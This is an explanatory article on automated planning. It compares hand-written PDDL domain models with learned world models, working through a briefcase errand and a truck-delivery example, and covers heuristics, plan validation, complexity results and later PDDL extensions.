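# Learned World Models and Hand-Written Domain Knowledge in AI Planning

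## What a planner has to know

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before taking them. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the current situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes planning as a predictive model plus a search over the options. The same search program can plan for a harbour, a warehouse or a household robot, but each needs its own model because they work differently. Somebody has to write down what the actions do in each case, or a system has to learn it.

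Early in the field's history, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, split intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents the world, and a "heuristic" part, which uses that representation to work out what to do. They list several questions that should be answerable from the representation, including "What will happen if I do a certain action?"

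### An errand in three steps

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) has been the standard notation for hand-written models since 1998. Its first manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), uses an example from an earlier researcher, Pednault. Someone at home has a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside. The goal is to get the briefcase and the dictionary to the office and keep the paycheck at home. The three kinds of action are putting a thing into the briefcase, taking a thing out, and carrying the briefcase and its contents to another place.

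Leaving for the office straight away takes the paycheck along with the briefcase, but the paycheck should stay at home. Packing the dictionary before leaving doesn't fix this. The plan that works is to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in, and then leave. The first two steps don't bring the goal any closer by themselves, since the paycheck is still at home and the briefcase and dictionary still aren't at the office. A planner can see the value of these steps only by predicting the effect of the trip that follows.

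Ghallab and colleagues put this into symbols. A planning domain is a tuple Σ = (S, A, γ, cost). S is a finite set of states, where a state is a description of everything relevant at one moment, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from taking action a in state s. Where γ(s, a) has no value, the action is impossible in that state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and its outcome comes from applying γ over and over:

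γ(s, ⟨⟩) = s

γ(s, a·π) = γ(γ(s, a), π)

Here ⟨⟩ is the empty plan and a·π is the plan that begins with a and continues with π. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A plan solves the problem if its outcome from s₀ is a goal state. An optimal solution has the lowest total cost.

For the errand, one could write γ out as a table. The briefcase has two possible places, and each of the other two things can be inside it, loose at home or loose at the office, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. With ten things to carry there would be 118,098 states, which is why rules about objects are preferred. The single rule "carrying the briefcase moves its contents" holds for any number of things.

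Such rules deliberately leave out a great deal. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish descriptive models, which give the conditions and results of an action, from operational models, which describe how to perform it. A descriptive model of opening a door may only change the door's state from "closed" to "open". To actually open it, a robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while monitoring the result. A planner that searched through all those details would run very slowly, and many of them, such as whether someone is standing in the way, are unknown at planning time.

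### Random effects and hidden facts

The errand is deterministic, meaning that the state and the action together determine the result. It is also fully observable, meaning that the person always knows the current state. These are two of the classical planning assumptions, which also include that the world changes only when the agent acts and that time is not modeled explicitly. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments satisfy all of these assumptions. They defend classical models because they are much simpler to build and use, and consider them acceptable where the resulting errors are rare and mild.

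When effects are random, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′ replaces γ. If the train to the office runs nine days in ten, the three-step plan works with probability 0.9. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), distinguishes distribution models, which give every outcome with its probability, from sample models, which produce one outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model lists every total from 12 to 72 with its probability, while a sample model produces a single total, as one throw of the dice would. Sample models are weaker but often much easier to obtain.

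Partial observability means that the agent receives only observations, which depend on the state without revealing all of it. Suppose the owner of the briefcase can't remember whether the paycheck is inside. There is then no single current state to plan from, only a belief, say 70% inside and 30% on the desk. The usual formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes as the natural starting point for defining a world model. After an action a and an observation o, the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

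b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum passes every state the agent considered possible through the transition model. The factor O(o | s′) is the probability of seeing o in state s′, so it gives more weight to states that fit what the agent saw. This makes looking inside the briefcase worth planning, even though it moves nothing.

Planning without the classical assumptions is much harder in the worst case. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) gives the complexity results. Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete, and complete algorithms can need time exponential in the number of variables. When some facts are hidden and effects are unpredictable, planning from a compact description is 2-EXP-complete, so the worst case is doubly exponential. Planners often do far better than these bounds in practice, but the bounds help explain why people keep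 using simple models even for complicated worlds.

### Models, policies and search advice

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. "If the paycheck is in the briefcase and you are at home, take it out" is part of a policy. It doesn't predict what will happen if the agent takes the paycheck out or does something else.

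If the goal changes so that the paycheck has to go to the bank by way of the office, a planner can still use the same model, but the old policy no longer works. Dittadi and Bolander (2018), in *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, tested a similar change in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Their program learned the effects of moves from play and used them to plan. When they changed the task so that at least one box had to stand next to each target, the program needed no further training. A learned policy would have needed retraining on a new reward.

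Models can also reduce the amount of real experience a program needs. The Sutton and Barto chapter reports a test in a maze of 47 states with Dyna-Q, a program that stores each observed transition in a table and uses the table to rehearse between real moves. Dyna-Q took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal behaviour without rehearsal, and three with 50 rehearsed steps for every real one. But relying on the table can keep a program from finding a better route. In a second maze, the experimenters opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and two of the three programs tested never found it. Their tables did not contain the shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to find it. The third program, which did find it, had a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time.

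Policies have their own advantages. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) points out that a controller without a model can act in an environment it has no prior information about, though it has to explore. Ghallab and colleagues recommend learned policies for low-level skills such as grasping, where people have trouble formalising what they do. They also warn that these policies are usually black boxes, difficult to explain or verify, which matters for a robot that works beside people.

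Search advice concerns where a planner should look first, so it describes the search rather than the world. The designers of PDDL tried to keep it out of the language, so that a PDDL description would express the "physics" of a domain and no "advice". In an example from their manual, a planner's user might mark the arrival of a briefcase's contents at the office as the main effect of a trip and their departure from home as a side effect. The planner would then consider a trip when it needs something at the office, but never merely to get something out of the house.

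A planner can now work out much of this advice for itself. Geffner describes the standard method, which is to solve an easier version of the problem where actions make new facts true but never make old ones false. In that version of the errand, the paycheck can be at the office and still at home, so packing the dictionary and leaving is enough. This plan has two steps, so the planner estimates that the goal is two steps away, when it is actually three. Such an estimate can be wrong and still be useful. Bad advice slows the planner or, at worst, makes it miss a plan that exists, whereas an error in the model can produce a plan that looks correct but fails when someone carries it out.

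### What "world model" means

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The phrase "world model" has since come to cover quite different things. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by whether they produce images (renderers), states (simulators) or actions (planners). Its "planners" include policies, so the term is broader there than in the sense above. The Shanghai team instead distinguishes models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting the next one, and holds that prediction should serve understanding.

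*World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition of a world model. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states conditioned on actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but don't necessarily let anyone control what happens. This distinction is the one that matters for planning. A video generator that takes no action as input may produce a flawless video of a briefcase arriving at an office, but it can't be used to compare leaving now with unpacking first.

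Here a world model is anything that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action, whether people wrote it or a system learned it. Some definitions are narrower. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the typical one as three probability distributions, for transitions, observations and rewards. But *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, treats predicting the next state from the current state and an action as the most standard form, and includes symbolic models that predict changes in the relations between objects. Under the broad definition, the rules of the briefcase errand are a world model, and so is a neural network that predicts the next state as a vector of numbers.

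### What people supply and what a system learns

In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook, Nau (2025) lists three problems with hand-written models. They take a lot of work to write and debug, are sensitive to their authors' initial assumptions, and adapt poorly to new environments. Learning from experience can automate some of this work. But "hand-written" and "learned" are poor labels for a whole system, because a planner needs several kinds of knowledge, and each can come from a different source.

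A planner first needs a vocabulary, which is the set of predicates and numeric quantities the system uses to describe states. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of particular objects, such as at(dictionary, office). The model can't predict, and a goal can't include, anything the vocabulary omits. The planner also needs to know which actions are available, and each action's preconditions (what must be true before anyone can take it) and effects (what it changes). A domain model is a symbolic world model that sets all this out, together with the kinds of object.

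A planner also has to know what resources actions use up, what the goal is, and any constraints on acceptable plans. A second plan for the errand is to carry the briefcase to the office with the paycheck in it, carry it back, and only then unpack, repack and leave. This plan reaches the goal in five actions and three trips. If each trip costs a train fare, a planner that counts fares will prefer the short plan. If the paycheck must never leave the house, the long plan is unacceptable regardless of fares. No description of the final state can express that constraint, because both plans end in the same state.

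The table compares the errand with two systems that learn. One is a family of algorithms, described in the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues, that infers rules from recorded actions and the states before and after them. The other is the Sokoban program.

| Item | Briefcase errand (all hand-written) | Ghallab and colleagues: action learning | Dittadi and Bolander: Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | at, in | supplied by people | supplied: a grid of pixel values and the player's position |
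| Available actions | put in, take out, carry | names supplied | supplied, with one neural network for each |
| Preconditions and effects | carrying moves the contents | learned | learned |
| Resources | train fares, if anyone counts them | not learned | none |
| Goal | two things at the office, one at home | separate from the learning task | supplied as a test on states |
| Constraints on plans | paycheck never leaves the house | not learned | none |

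Both systems count as learning a model, but people supplied most of the rows in both. The Sokoban program also had help that the table doesn't show. Its designers assumed that a move affects only a small square of cells around the player. This assumption lets the program apply what it learns from one training level to levels of different sizes. On the largest test levels, which had 30 by 30 cells and eight boxes, the designers also gave the search a simple hand-made estimate of distance.

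A system can also combine a hand-written world model with learned skill. The programs that reached top play in chess and Go by playing against themselves learned how to choose moves, but, as Geffner notes, they were given the rules of the game.

It is easiest to see how much people must still decide in domains with no obvious vocabulary, such as mobile networks. *Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* (2026) asks whether a network's state would be an electromagnetic field, a list of queue lengths, a map of traffic, an operator's policy, or all of these jointly. The actions could likewise be anything from steering a radio beam to changing a routing rule. Until someone settles such questions, the paper argues, a wireless world model is "not yet a model, but only a metaphor". More data will not settle them, because their answers determine what to record.

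## How PDDL describes a problem and how a planner uses the description

PDDL's way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a program that planned for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, observed that a simple table or list can usually represent the state of a puzzle, but a robot needs many facts about its own position, the objects around it, the open spaces and the boundaries. STRIPS stored these facts as logical formulas, such as ATR(a) for "the robot is at location a" and AT(B, b) for "box B is at location b". Fikes and Nilsson called one such set of formulas a "world model", but it would now be called a state.

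### From STRIPS to PDDL

An earlier system, by Cordell Green, expressed everything in logic, including the effects of actions, and found plans by proving theorems. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain its most serious drawback in *STRIPS*, a technical note that predates the finished program. Green's system needed an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged. Boxes usually stay put when the robot moves, so an axiom had to state this. If a plan depended on where box B was, the system might have to prove after every move that B was still there. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS avoided it by having each operator (the STRIPS word for an action) list only the relations it affects, and the program treats everything else as unchanged.

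An operator has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For push(k, m, n), which pushes object k from m to n, the precondition is that the robot and k are both at m. The delete list removes those two facts, and the add list puts the robot and k at n.

This convention can give wrong results for facts derived from other facts. Suppose the program works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores that conclusion. Pushing one box away makes the conclusion false, even though the push operator doesn't list that change. STRIPS therefore recorded the basic facts on which each derived fact depended. In the 1998 PDDL manual, Ghallab and colleagues instead let people define a predicate such as `above` in terms of `on`, but forbid actions from changing `above` directly.

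To find a plan, STRIPS tried to prove the goal from the current state. When the proof got stuck, it looked for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue and made that operator's precondition the next goal. Fikes and Nilsson also considered applying every possible operator to the initial state, then to each resulting state, until one satisfied the goal. They rejected this simpler method because the tree of states would grow too large.

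A committee under Drew McDermott wrote PDDL for the planning competition at the 1998 AIPS conference, so that different planners could read the same problems and people could compare the results. The competition had five contestants and no clear-cut winner, according to ICAPS's official event page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*. The first round had one track for plain STRIPS problems and another for ADL, a richer notation by Pednault, who also devised the briefcase errand.

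Ghallab and colleagues expected few planners to handle the whole language, so a domain file lists the features it requires, and a planner can reject a file if it doesn't support them. According to Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners do indeed support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

The committee wanted the language to state only a domain's physics, without search advice, and expected that almost every planner would therefore need extra annotations, each in its own way. It wrote of the notation's "almost perverse aura of neutrality". In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long kept the same aim when they extended the language for the 2002 competition, but conceded that no model is pure physics, because every model simplifies and the choice of simplification can influence how people and programs use it. They also report that the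 1998 language's notation for breaking large tasks into smaller ones was never widely adopted, because the planners that work this way differ too much from one another and their domain files often describe how to find solutions as well as how the domain behaves.

The original version of PDDL had a form of numeric variable, but according to ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, nobody used it. Fox and Long later settled the numeric syntax that the following example uses for fuel.

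### A delivery problem in two files

A truck starts in city A with 10 units of fuel. A package in city B has to get to city C. One road joins A and B and takes 4 units of fuel in either direction. Another joins B and C and takes 5. The truck can move, load and unload.

PDDL splits this into two files. The domain file contains what is true of every delivery problem of this kind:

```
(define (domain delivery)
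  (:requirements :strips :typing :fluents)
  (:types city thing - object
          truck package - thing)
  (:predicates (at ?x - thing ?c - city)
               (in ?p - package ?t - truck)
               (road ?from ?to - city))
  (:functions (fuel ?t - truck)                ; resource
              (fuel-needed ?from ?to - city))

  (:action move                                ; action
    :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
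    :precondition (and (at ?t ?from)
        (road ?from ?to)                       ; constraint
        (>= (fuel ?t) (fuel-needed ?from ?to))) ; constraint
    :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from))
        (at ?t ?to)
        (decrease (fuel ?t)                    ; resource use
                  (fuel-needed ?from ?to))))

  (:action load                                ; action
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
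    :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
    :effect (and (not (at ?p ?c)) (in ?p ?t)))

  (:action unload                              ; action
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (at ?t ?c))
    :effect (and (not (in ?p ?t)) (at ?p ?c))))
```

A question mark marks a variable, a semicolon starts a comment, and symbols such as `>=` come before the things they compare. The problem file adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal:

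```
(define (problem b-to-c)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects truck1 - truck
            package1 - package
            A B C - city)
  (:init (at truck1 A)
         (at package1 B)
         (road A B) (road B A)
         (road B C) (road C B)
         (= (fuel truck1) 10)                  ; resource
         (= (fuel-needed A B) 4)
         (= (fuel-needed B A) 4)
         (= (fuel-needed B C) 5)
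         (= (fuel-needed C B) 5))
  (:goal (at package1 C)))                     ; goal
```

Each road appears twice because, as Fox and Long explain, symmetric relations have to be listed in full. The goal mentions only the package, so the truck may end up anywhere. Fuel is a number that one action reduces, and critics question how well this approach works for more complicated resources. With an optional line such as `(:metric maximize (fuel truck1))`, the best plan would be the one that leaves the most fuel. The same initial state and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different metrics.

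The constraints here are preconditions of `move`, which require a road and enough fuel for the truck to drive it. A precondition can only restrict a single step, so it can't easily express a rule about a whole plan, such as keeping the paycheck at home throughout the briefcase errand. The 1998 manual included "safety constraints", but a plan could violate one along the way as long as it held again at the end. A plan that took the paycheck to the office and back would have been allowed. In 2006, PDDL3.0 added constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan goes through.

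While the package is in the truck, it has no `at` fact, so `move` doesn't need to mention the cargo. In the manual's briefcase domain, things inside the briefcase keep their own locations, so the action that carries the briefcase needs a conditional effect that covers all objects and moves the ones inside. A plain STRIPS planner can't handle the briefcase domain, but it could handle the truck domain if the fuel were removed.

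### Executing the plan

A state consists of the facts that are true at one moment and the current values of the numbers. For the facts, let pre(a), add(a) and del(a) be the preconditions, added facts and deleted facts of an action a. The transition function is then

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)   if pre(a) holds in s,

and it has no value otherwise. PDDL has no separate delete list, so `(not (at ?t ?from))` among the effects does that job. Increases and decreases update the numbers.

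An action deletes facts before it adds them. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) gives this rule in its formal definition of PDDL. The order matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact. For example, a trip from A to A both deletes and adds the fact that the truck is at A. Deleting first leaves the truck at A, whereas adding first would leave it with no location.

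The files rely on two conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from `:init` is false. The five objects allow 16 possible facts (six with `at`, one with `in` and nine with `road`), and `:init` lists six of them. The other ten are false, including a direct road from A to C. Under the second convention, which comes from STRIPS, anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same. For example, loading the package doesn't change the truck's position, the roads or the fuel.

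A small slip can therefore make a problem unsolvable. In a sample problem by Fox and Long, a truck in Rome has enough fuel for one trip and has to reach Paris. The line for the direct route contains the misspelling "acessible". Read literally, the file has no direct route, and the detour through Berlin takes two trips, so the problem has no solution. A syntax checker would catch this error because the domain file declares no predicate with that spelling, but it wouldn't catch a route that someone forgot to list.

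Here is the four-step plan for the delivery, with the facts that each action changes:

| Step | Action | Deleted | Added | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 10 |
| 1 | move truck from A to B | truck at A | truck at B | 6 |
| 2 | load package at B | package at B | package in truck | 6 |
| 3 | move truck from B to C | truck at B | truck at C | 1 |
| 4 | unload package at C | package in truck | package at C | 1 |

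Each action's preconditions hold when the action is applied. Step 3 comes closest to failing, since it needs 5 units and the truck has 6. The truck ends up stuck in C with one unit left, but the plan is valid because the goal sets no condition on the truck.

### Grounding the actions

Before searching, many planners turn the action schemas into grounded actions by replacing the parameters with particular objects. Each of the three schemas has three parameters, so trying every combination of five objects would give 3 × 5³ = 375 actions, most of them nonsense, such as loading a city into a package. The types reduce this to 15 actions, with nine moves, three loads and three unloads. Five of the moves need a road that doesn't exist, and no action builds roads, so the planner can discard them. Ignoring fuel, four moves, three loads and three unloads remain.

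In general, t trucks, p packages, c cities and r one-way roads give t × r moves, t × p × c loads and the same number of unloads. A delivery company with 10 trucks, 100 packages, 50 cities and 200 one-way roads would have 2,000 moves, 50,000 loads and 50,000 unloads. A computer can easily store these 102,000 actions, but the number of states grows much faster. If one ignores fuel, the small example has only 12 states, because the truck can be in three places and the package in four, while the company has 50¹⁰ × 60¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹⁵.

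Schemas with many parameters cause trouble sooner, since k parameters and n objects can give up to nᵏ grounded actions. Fox and Long don't allow numbers as parameters, partly because there are infinitely many numbers and a planner could never finish listing the actions. An action for flying at a chosen altitude can take the altitude as a parameter only if someone first reduces it to a finite set of levels. Fox and Long also object on philosophical grounds, because they hold that numbers exist in the world only as values of objects' attributes.

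Before PDDL had a settled syntax for numbers, people could represent fuel levels as objects. The delivery problem would then need 11 objects, for 0 to 10 units, and a separate move for each possible fuel level before departure. The A–B road would need seven moves in each direction and the B–C road six, for a total of 26 instead of the four needed when fuel is a number.

### A heuristic from the description alone

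The planner must now decide which actions to try first. As in the briefcase errand, it can estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring all deletions. Researchers call such an estimate a heuristic. In the delivery problem, ignoring deletions means that a truck that drives from A to B is in both cities at once.

Leaving fuel aside for now, the planner can estimate how many actions it takes to make each fact true. The estimate is 0 for facts that are already true. For any other fact, it is 1 for the action that adds the fact, plus the estimate for that action's preconditions. If several actions add the same fact, the planner uses the lowest estimate. When an action has several preconditions, the planner can use either the largest of their estimates or the sum.

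| Fact | Action that adds it | Cost using the largest | Cost using the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck at A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| package at B | already true | 0 | 0 |
| truck at B | move from A to B | 1 | 1 |
| truck at C | move from B to C | 2 | 2 |
| package in truck | load at B | 2 | 2 |
| package at C | unload at C | 3 | 5 |

The real distance is four. Taking the maximum gives three, because it treats loading the package and driving on to C as if they could happen at the same time. Taking the sum gives five, because it counts the trip from A to B twice, once for fetching the package and once for getting to C. A more careful estimate, called h⁺, is the length of the shortest plan for the simplified problem. Here that plan is to move, load, move and unload, so h⁺ equals the real distance of four.

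Planners usually approximate h⁺ because computing it exactly is hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) shows that if all preconditions and effects are positive, an algorithm can find some plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-complete even if every action has just one precondition and one effect, and most researchers take NP-completeness to rule out a fast general method. Approximating h⁺ is still worthwhile because Betz and Helmert (2009), who wrote special programs to compute it in particular domains, found it very informative compared with other leading heuristics.

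From the initial state only one action is possible, which is to drive to B. There the truck has three options, and the estimates separate them well:

| Next action | h⁺ afterwards | Real distance, ignoring fuel | Fuel left | Real distance, counting fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| load the package | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| move on to C | 3 | 4 | 1 | no plan |
| move back to A | 4 | 4 | 2 | no plan |

Loading has the lowest estimate, so a planner that follows h⁺ will load the package. The estimate for driving on to C is too low because, in the simplified problem, the truck still counts as being in C after it drives back to fetch the package.

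A planner can simplify fuel in the same way, by ignoring every decrease. In two of the three cases the truck has too little fuel to leave the city it is in, so the goal is out of reach even in the simplified problem and the planner can drop those branches at once. If the truck had set out with 8 units, there would be no plan, because the delivery takes 9. But in the simplified problem the truck would always have 8 units, which is enough for either road, so the estimate would still be four. The planner would discover that no plan exists only by searching.

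Two groups independently proposed this kind of heuristic in the mid-1990s. The most successful automatic planner at the 2000 competition used it to search forward from the initial state. Fikes and Nilsson had considered forward search impractical, but they lacked a fast way to tell which branches to ignore.

### New problems and mechanical checks

One domain file works with any number of problem files. A new city D beyond C needs an object, two road facts and two fuel figures in the problem file. A second truck needs another object, a starting place and a tank. The actions stay the same and nothing needs retraining. The goal can change just as easily. If the truck also has to return to A, the shortest plan has six steps and uses 18 units of fuel, so with 10 units there is no plan.

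A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid according to the model. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever the model allows one. If the number of states is finite, a complete planner can also show that no plan exists, as with the return trip.

Checking a plan is far simpler than finding one. A validator starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies the update rule and finally tests the goal. If the delivery plan omitted the loading step, the check would fail at `unload` because the package wouldn't be in the truck. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the program that validated several thousand plans from the 2002 competition. They later extended it to suggest repairs for flawed plans, and used it in a space operations project where people and software build plans together.

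Checking a planner's output is useful even when someone has already proved the planner sound. Howey and colleagues point out that such a proof depends on its authors' interpretation of PDDL. Two planners can both be sound by their authors' definitions, yet one can produce a plan that is invalid under the other's. A shared validator checks every plan against the same interpretation.

The validator can have bugs of its own. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL accepted some invalid plans and crashed on some correct input. They wrote their definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator matches it. Their rule for applying an action takes three lines, compared with 75 lines of code in VAL, so a person can check it by reading it. Their validator is about as fast as VAL but supports less of PDDL. For example, it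 doesn't support the numeric test for fuel in `move`. They also left out a feature for declaring alternative parent types, because existing validators seem to interpret it differently.

All these guarantees apply only to the model. If the road from B to C really takes 7 units of fuel, the delivery plan will still pass every check, but the truck will run out of fuel before it reaches C. If someone forgets to list a road, a complete planner may correctly report that the model allows no plan, even though a driver could make the delivery.

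### Why planning is hard even with a perfect model

Classical planning is PSPACE-complete even if the description is flawless. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Bylander proved that this holds even when the description specifies the initial state and all the actions, every action is deterministic, and the question is only whether any plan exists.

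Planning is hard partly because the shortest plan can be extremely long. For example, n facts can represent the digits of a binary number, with true for 1 and false for 0. Each digit has an action that changes it from 0 to 1 and resets all the lower digits to 0, and the action is allowed only when all the lower digits are 1. The only useful action at each step adds 1 to the number, so getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions. With 20 facts, that is 1,048,575 actions.

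A planner can decide whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To check whether some plan of at most N steps leads from state S₁ to state S₂, Bylander's method tries every possible state S₃ as a halfway point and checks whether N/2 steps are enough to get from S₁ to S₃, and from S₃ to S₂. It splits each half the same way until only single actions remain. With n facts, about n rounds of halving are enough, and each round has to store only a few states, so the method needs little memory, though it can take an enormous amount of time.

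Planning can remain hard even when actions are simple. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when every action has two positive preconditions and two effects. If actions can't delete anything, it drops to NP-complete, because facts only accumulate and the shortest plan can't have more steps than there are facts. Bylander also showed that planning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, when every action has one precondition and one effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) revisits that case more than thirty years later.

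Bylander concluded that the results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planners that accept any domain file. But the results concern the worst case over all domains, and many individual domains are easy. In a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic test domain about stacking blocks, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it needs from the bottom up. Deliveries without fuel are also easy. If roads connect all the cities, the truck can take the packages one at a time.

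Limited fuel makes the problem harder. Suppose a package is waiting in every city and the truck must collect them all on one tank. The planner must then determine whether any route through all the cities is short enough, which is a version of the travelling salesman problem and NP-hard. The domain file differs only in one precondition and one effect of `move`. Some planners therefore accept hand-written search advice in addition to the domain model.

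## What PDDL leaves out, and what follows when the description is wrong

So far, the PDDL files for the truck delivery have been correct, and the delivery has been simple enough for PDDL to describe. Real problems often have features that PDDL can express only awkwardly or not at all. People also make mistakes when describing features that it can express well. A richer language helps with the first problem, but people can still write down a wrong number in it.

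### What Boddy and McDermott found missing

Besides settling the syntax for numbers, PDDL2.1 added durative actions, which take time. Fox and Long argued that the language was expressive enough to capture real problems. Boddy (2003), in *Imperfect Match*, agreed only in part. Fox and Long had named four planning systems applied to real problems, and Boddy pointed out that none was a conventional classical planner.

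One of Boddy's complaints concerns resources. PDDL2.1 can represent a tool that only one job can use at a time, a limit on weight or power, and a supply that runs down, but it handles them all inside actions. In the delivery file, apart from a declaration and some starting values, fuel appears only in a precondition and an effect of `move`. If ten trucks share one loading bay, every action that uses the bay has to check that it is free, occupy it and free it again. A person drawing up a schedule would start from the bay, list the trucks that need it and decide which goes when. Boddy holds that resolving such conflicts is the hard part in many real domains.

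Continuous variables can far outnumber discrete decisions in a planning problem. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) describes an oil refinery problem that Boddy and Johnson solved with a purpose-built program. The problem had 14,000 continuous variables, such as flow rates and volumes, and 18,000 constraints on them, but only about 40 discrete decisions. Precision also mattered, because Boddy and Johnson calculated that losing 1% of efficiency to approximation could cost a quarter of a million dollars a day.

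Boddy traced other gaps to how existing planners work. To keep the list of grounded actions finite, Fox and Long ruled out numeric parameters, which a planner would need to choose the exact shape of a trajectory. For the same reason, actions cannot create or destroy objects, such as an intermediate file in image processing.

PDDL2.1 also treats each durative action as a single unit. In one of Fox and Long's examples, heating water lasts exactly as long as the water takes to reach 100°C. If the planner later adds another action that warms the water, the duration of the heating action has to change. Boddy preferred to treat heating as a process that the agent starts and that continues by itself until the agent intervenes.

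He also objected that the notation for continuous change gave wrong answers for acceleration. Suppose a truck starts from rest and gains 2 metres per second every second. After ten seconds it is moving at 20 metres per second. Multiplying that speed by the time gives 200 metres, but the truck has covered only 100, because it was slower earlier. Calculating the correct distance requires integration, which the notation didn't provide.

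Events that the agent doesn't cause, such as a road closing at six o'clock, were another weak point. Fox and Long held that their continuous actions couldn't support such events, but Boddy didn't see why not. Fox and Long also let a number be "undefined" until an action sets it, to represent an unknown value. Boddy thought a language should either handle incomplete information directly or leave it for later.

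McDermott (2003), who had led the original PDDL committee, explains in his commentary *PDDL2.1 — The Art of the Possible?* why the language has no general functions. PDDL2.1 allows functions that stand for numbers, such as `(fuel truck1)` in the delivery file, but not functions that stand for objects, such as the midpoint of two locations. The midpoint of A and B would be a new location, the midpoint of A and that location would be another, and so on without end, so a planner could never list them all.

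McDermott explained this reasoning but didn't accept it as grounds for banning all such functions. A planner for assembly work might need a function for the top of a workpiece. The top of a top is meaningless, so the function adds only one object per workpiece and the list stays finite. He wanted people to be free to write any function, and planners to skip the problems they can't handle. But the restriction has a deeper justification than convenience. Corrêa (2025) notes in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* that planning with function symbols is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. McDermott's workpiece example avoids this difficulty because the function can't be applied to its own result.

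### What later languages added, and at what price

McDermott shared Boddy's view of processes. If an agent gets locked out of the kitchen while water is boiling, the water keeps boiling, but PDDL2.1 can't express this. The closest it comes is to require the agent to stay in the kitchen until the action ends, which makes the plan invalid if the agent leaves early.

PDDL+, also by Fox and Long, can express it. A process in PDDL+ changes numbers continuously for as long as its conditions hold, whatever the agent does. An event, such as daybreak, is an instantaneous change that happens as soon as its conditions hold. Their main example is a solar-powered lander, based on the Mars probe Beagle 2, that has to make two observations without letting its battery fall below a safety threshold. In one plan, the battery starts at 45% and falls to about 20%. It reaches this low point 2.95 hours after dawn,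 when the solar panels start to produce more power than the instruments use. No action starts or ends at that moment, so checking the battery only at the start and end of each action would miss the low point. In PDDL2.1, a similar plan with two activities needs 28 additional actions to simulate the battery and the sun.

No program can check every PDDL+ plan, because events can trigger further events, and Fox and Long show that a chain of events can imitate any computer program. The plan may then be valid only if that program eventually stops, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. A PDDL2.1 plan lists every moment at which something changes abruptly, so a validator can check it by simulating it. To make PDDL+ plans checkable too, Fox and Long rule out chains of events and limit the formulas to polynomials and some exponentials. They consider these restrictions compatible with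 realistic models.

PDDL3.0 added preferences, which are conditions that a plan may break for a penalty, as well as constraints on whole plans. These features concern which plans people would accept, so they don't address Boddy's complaints about describing the world. They also give the planner more to track. In the briefcase errand, a paycheck that is at home now may have been out earlier, so the planner has to record whether it has left as well as where it is.

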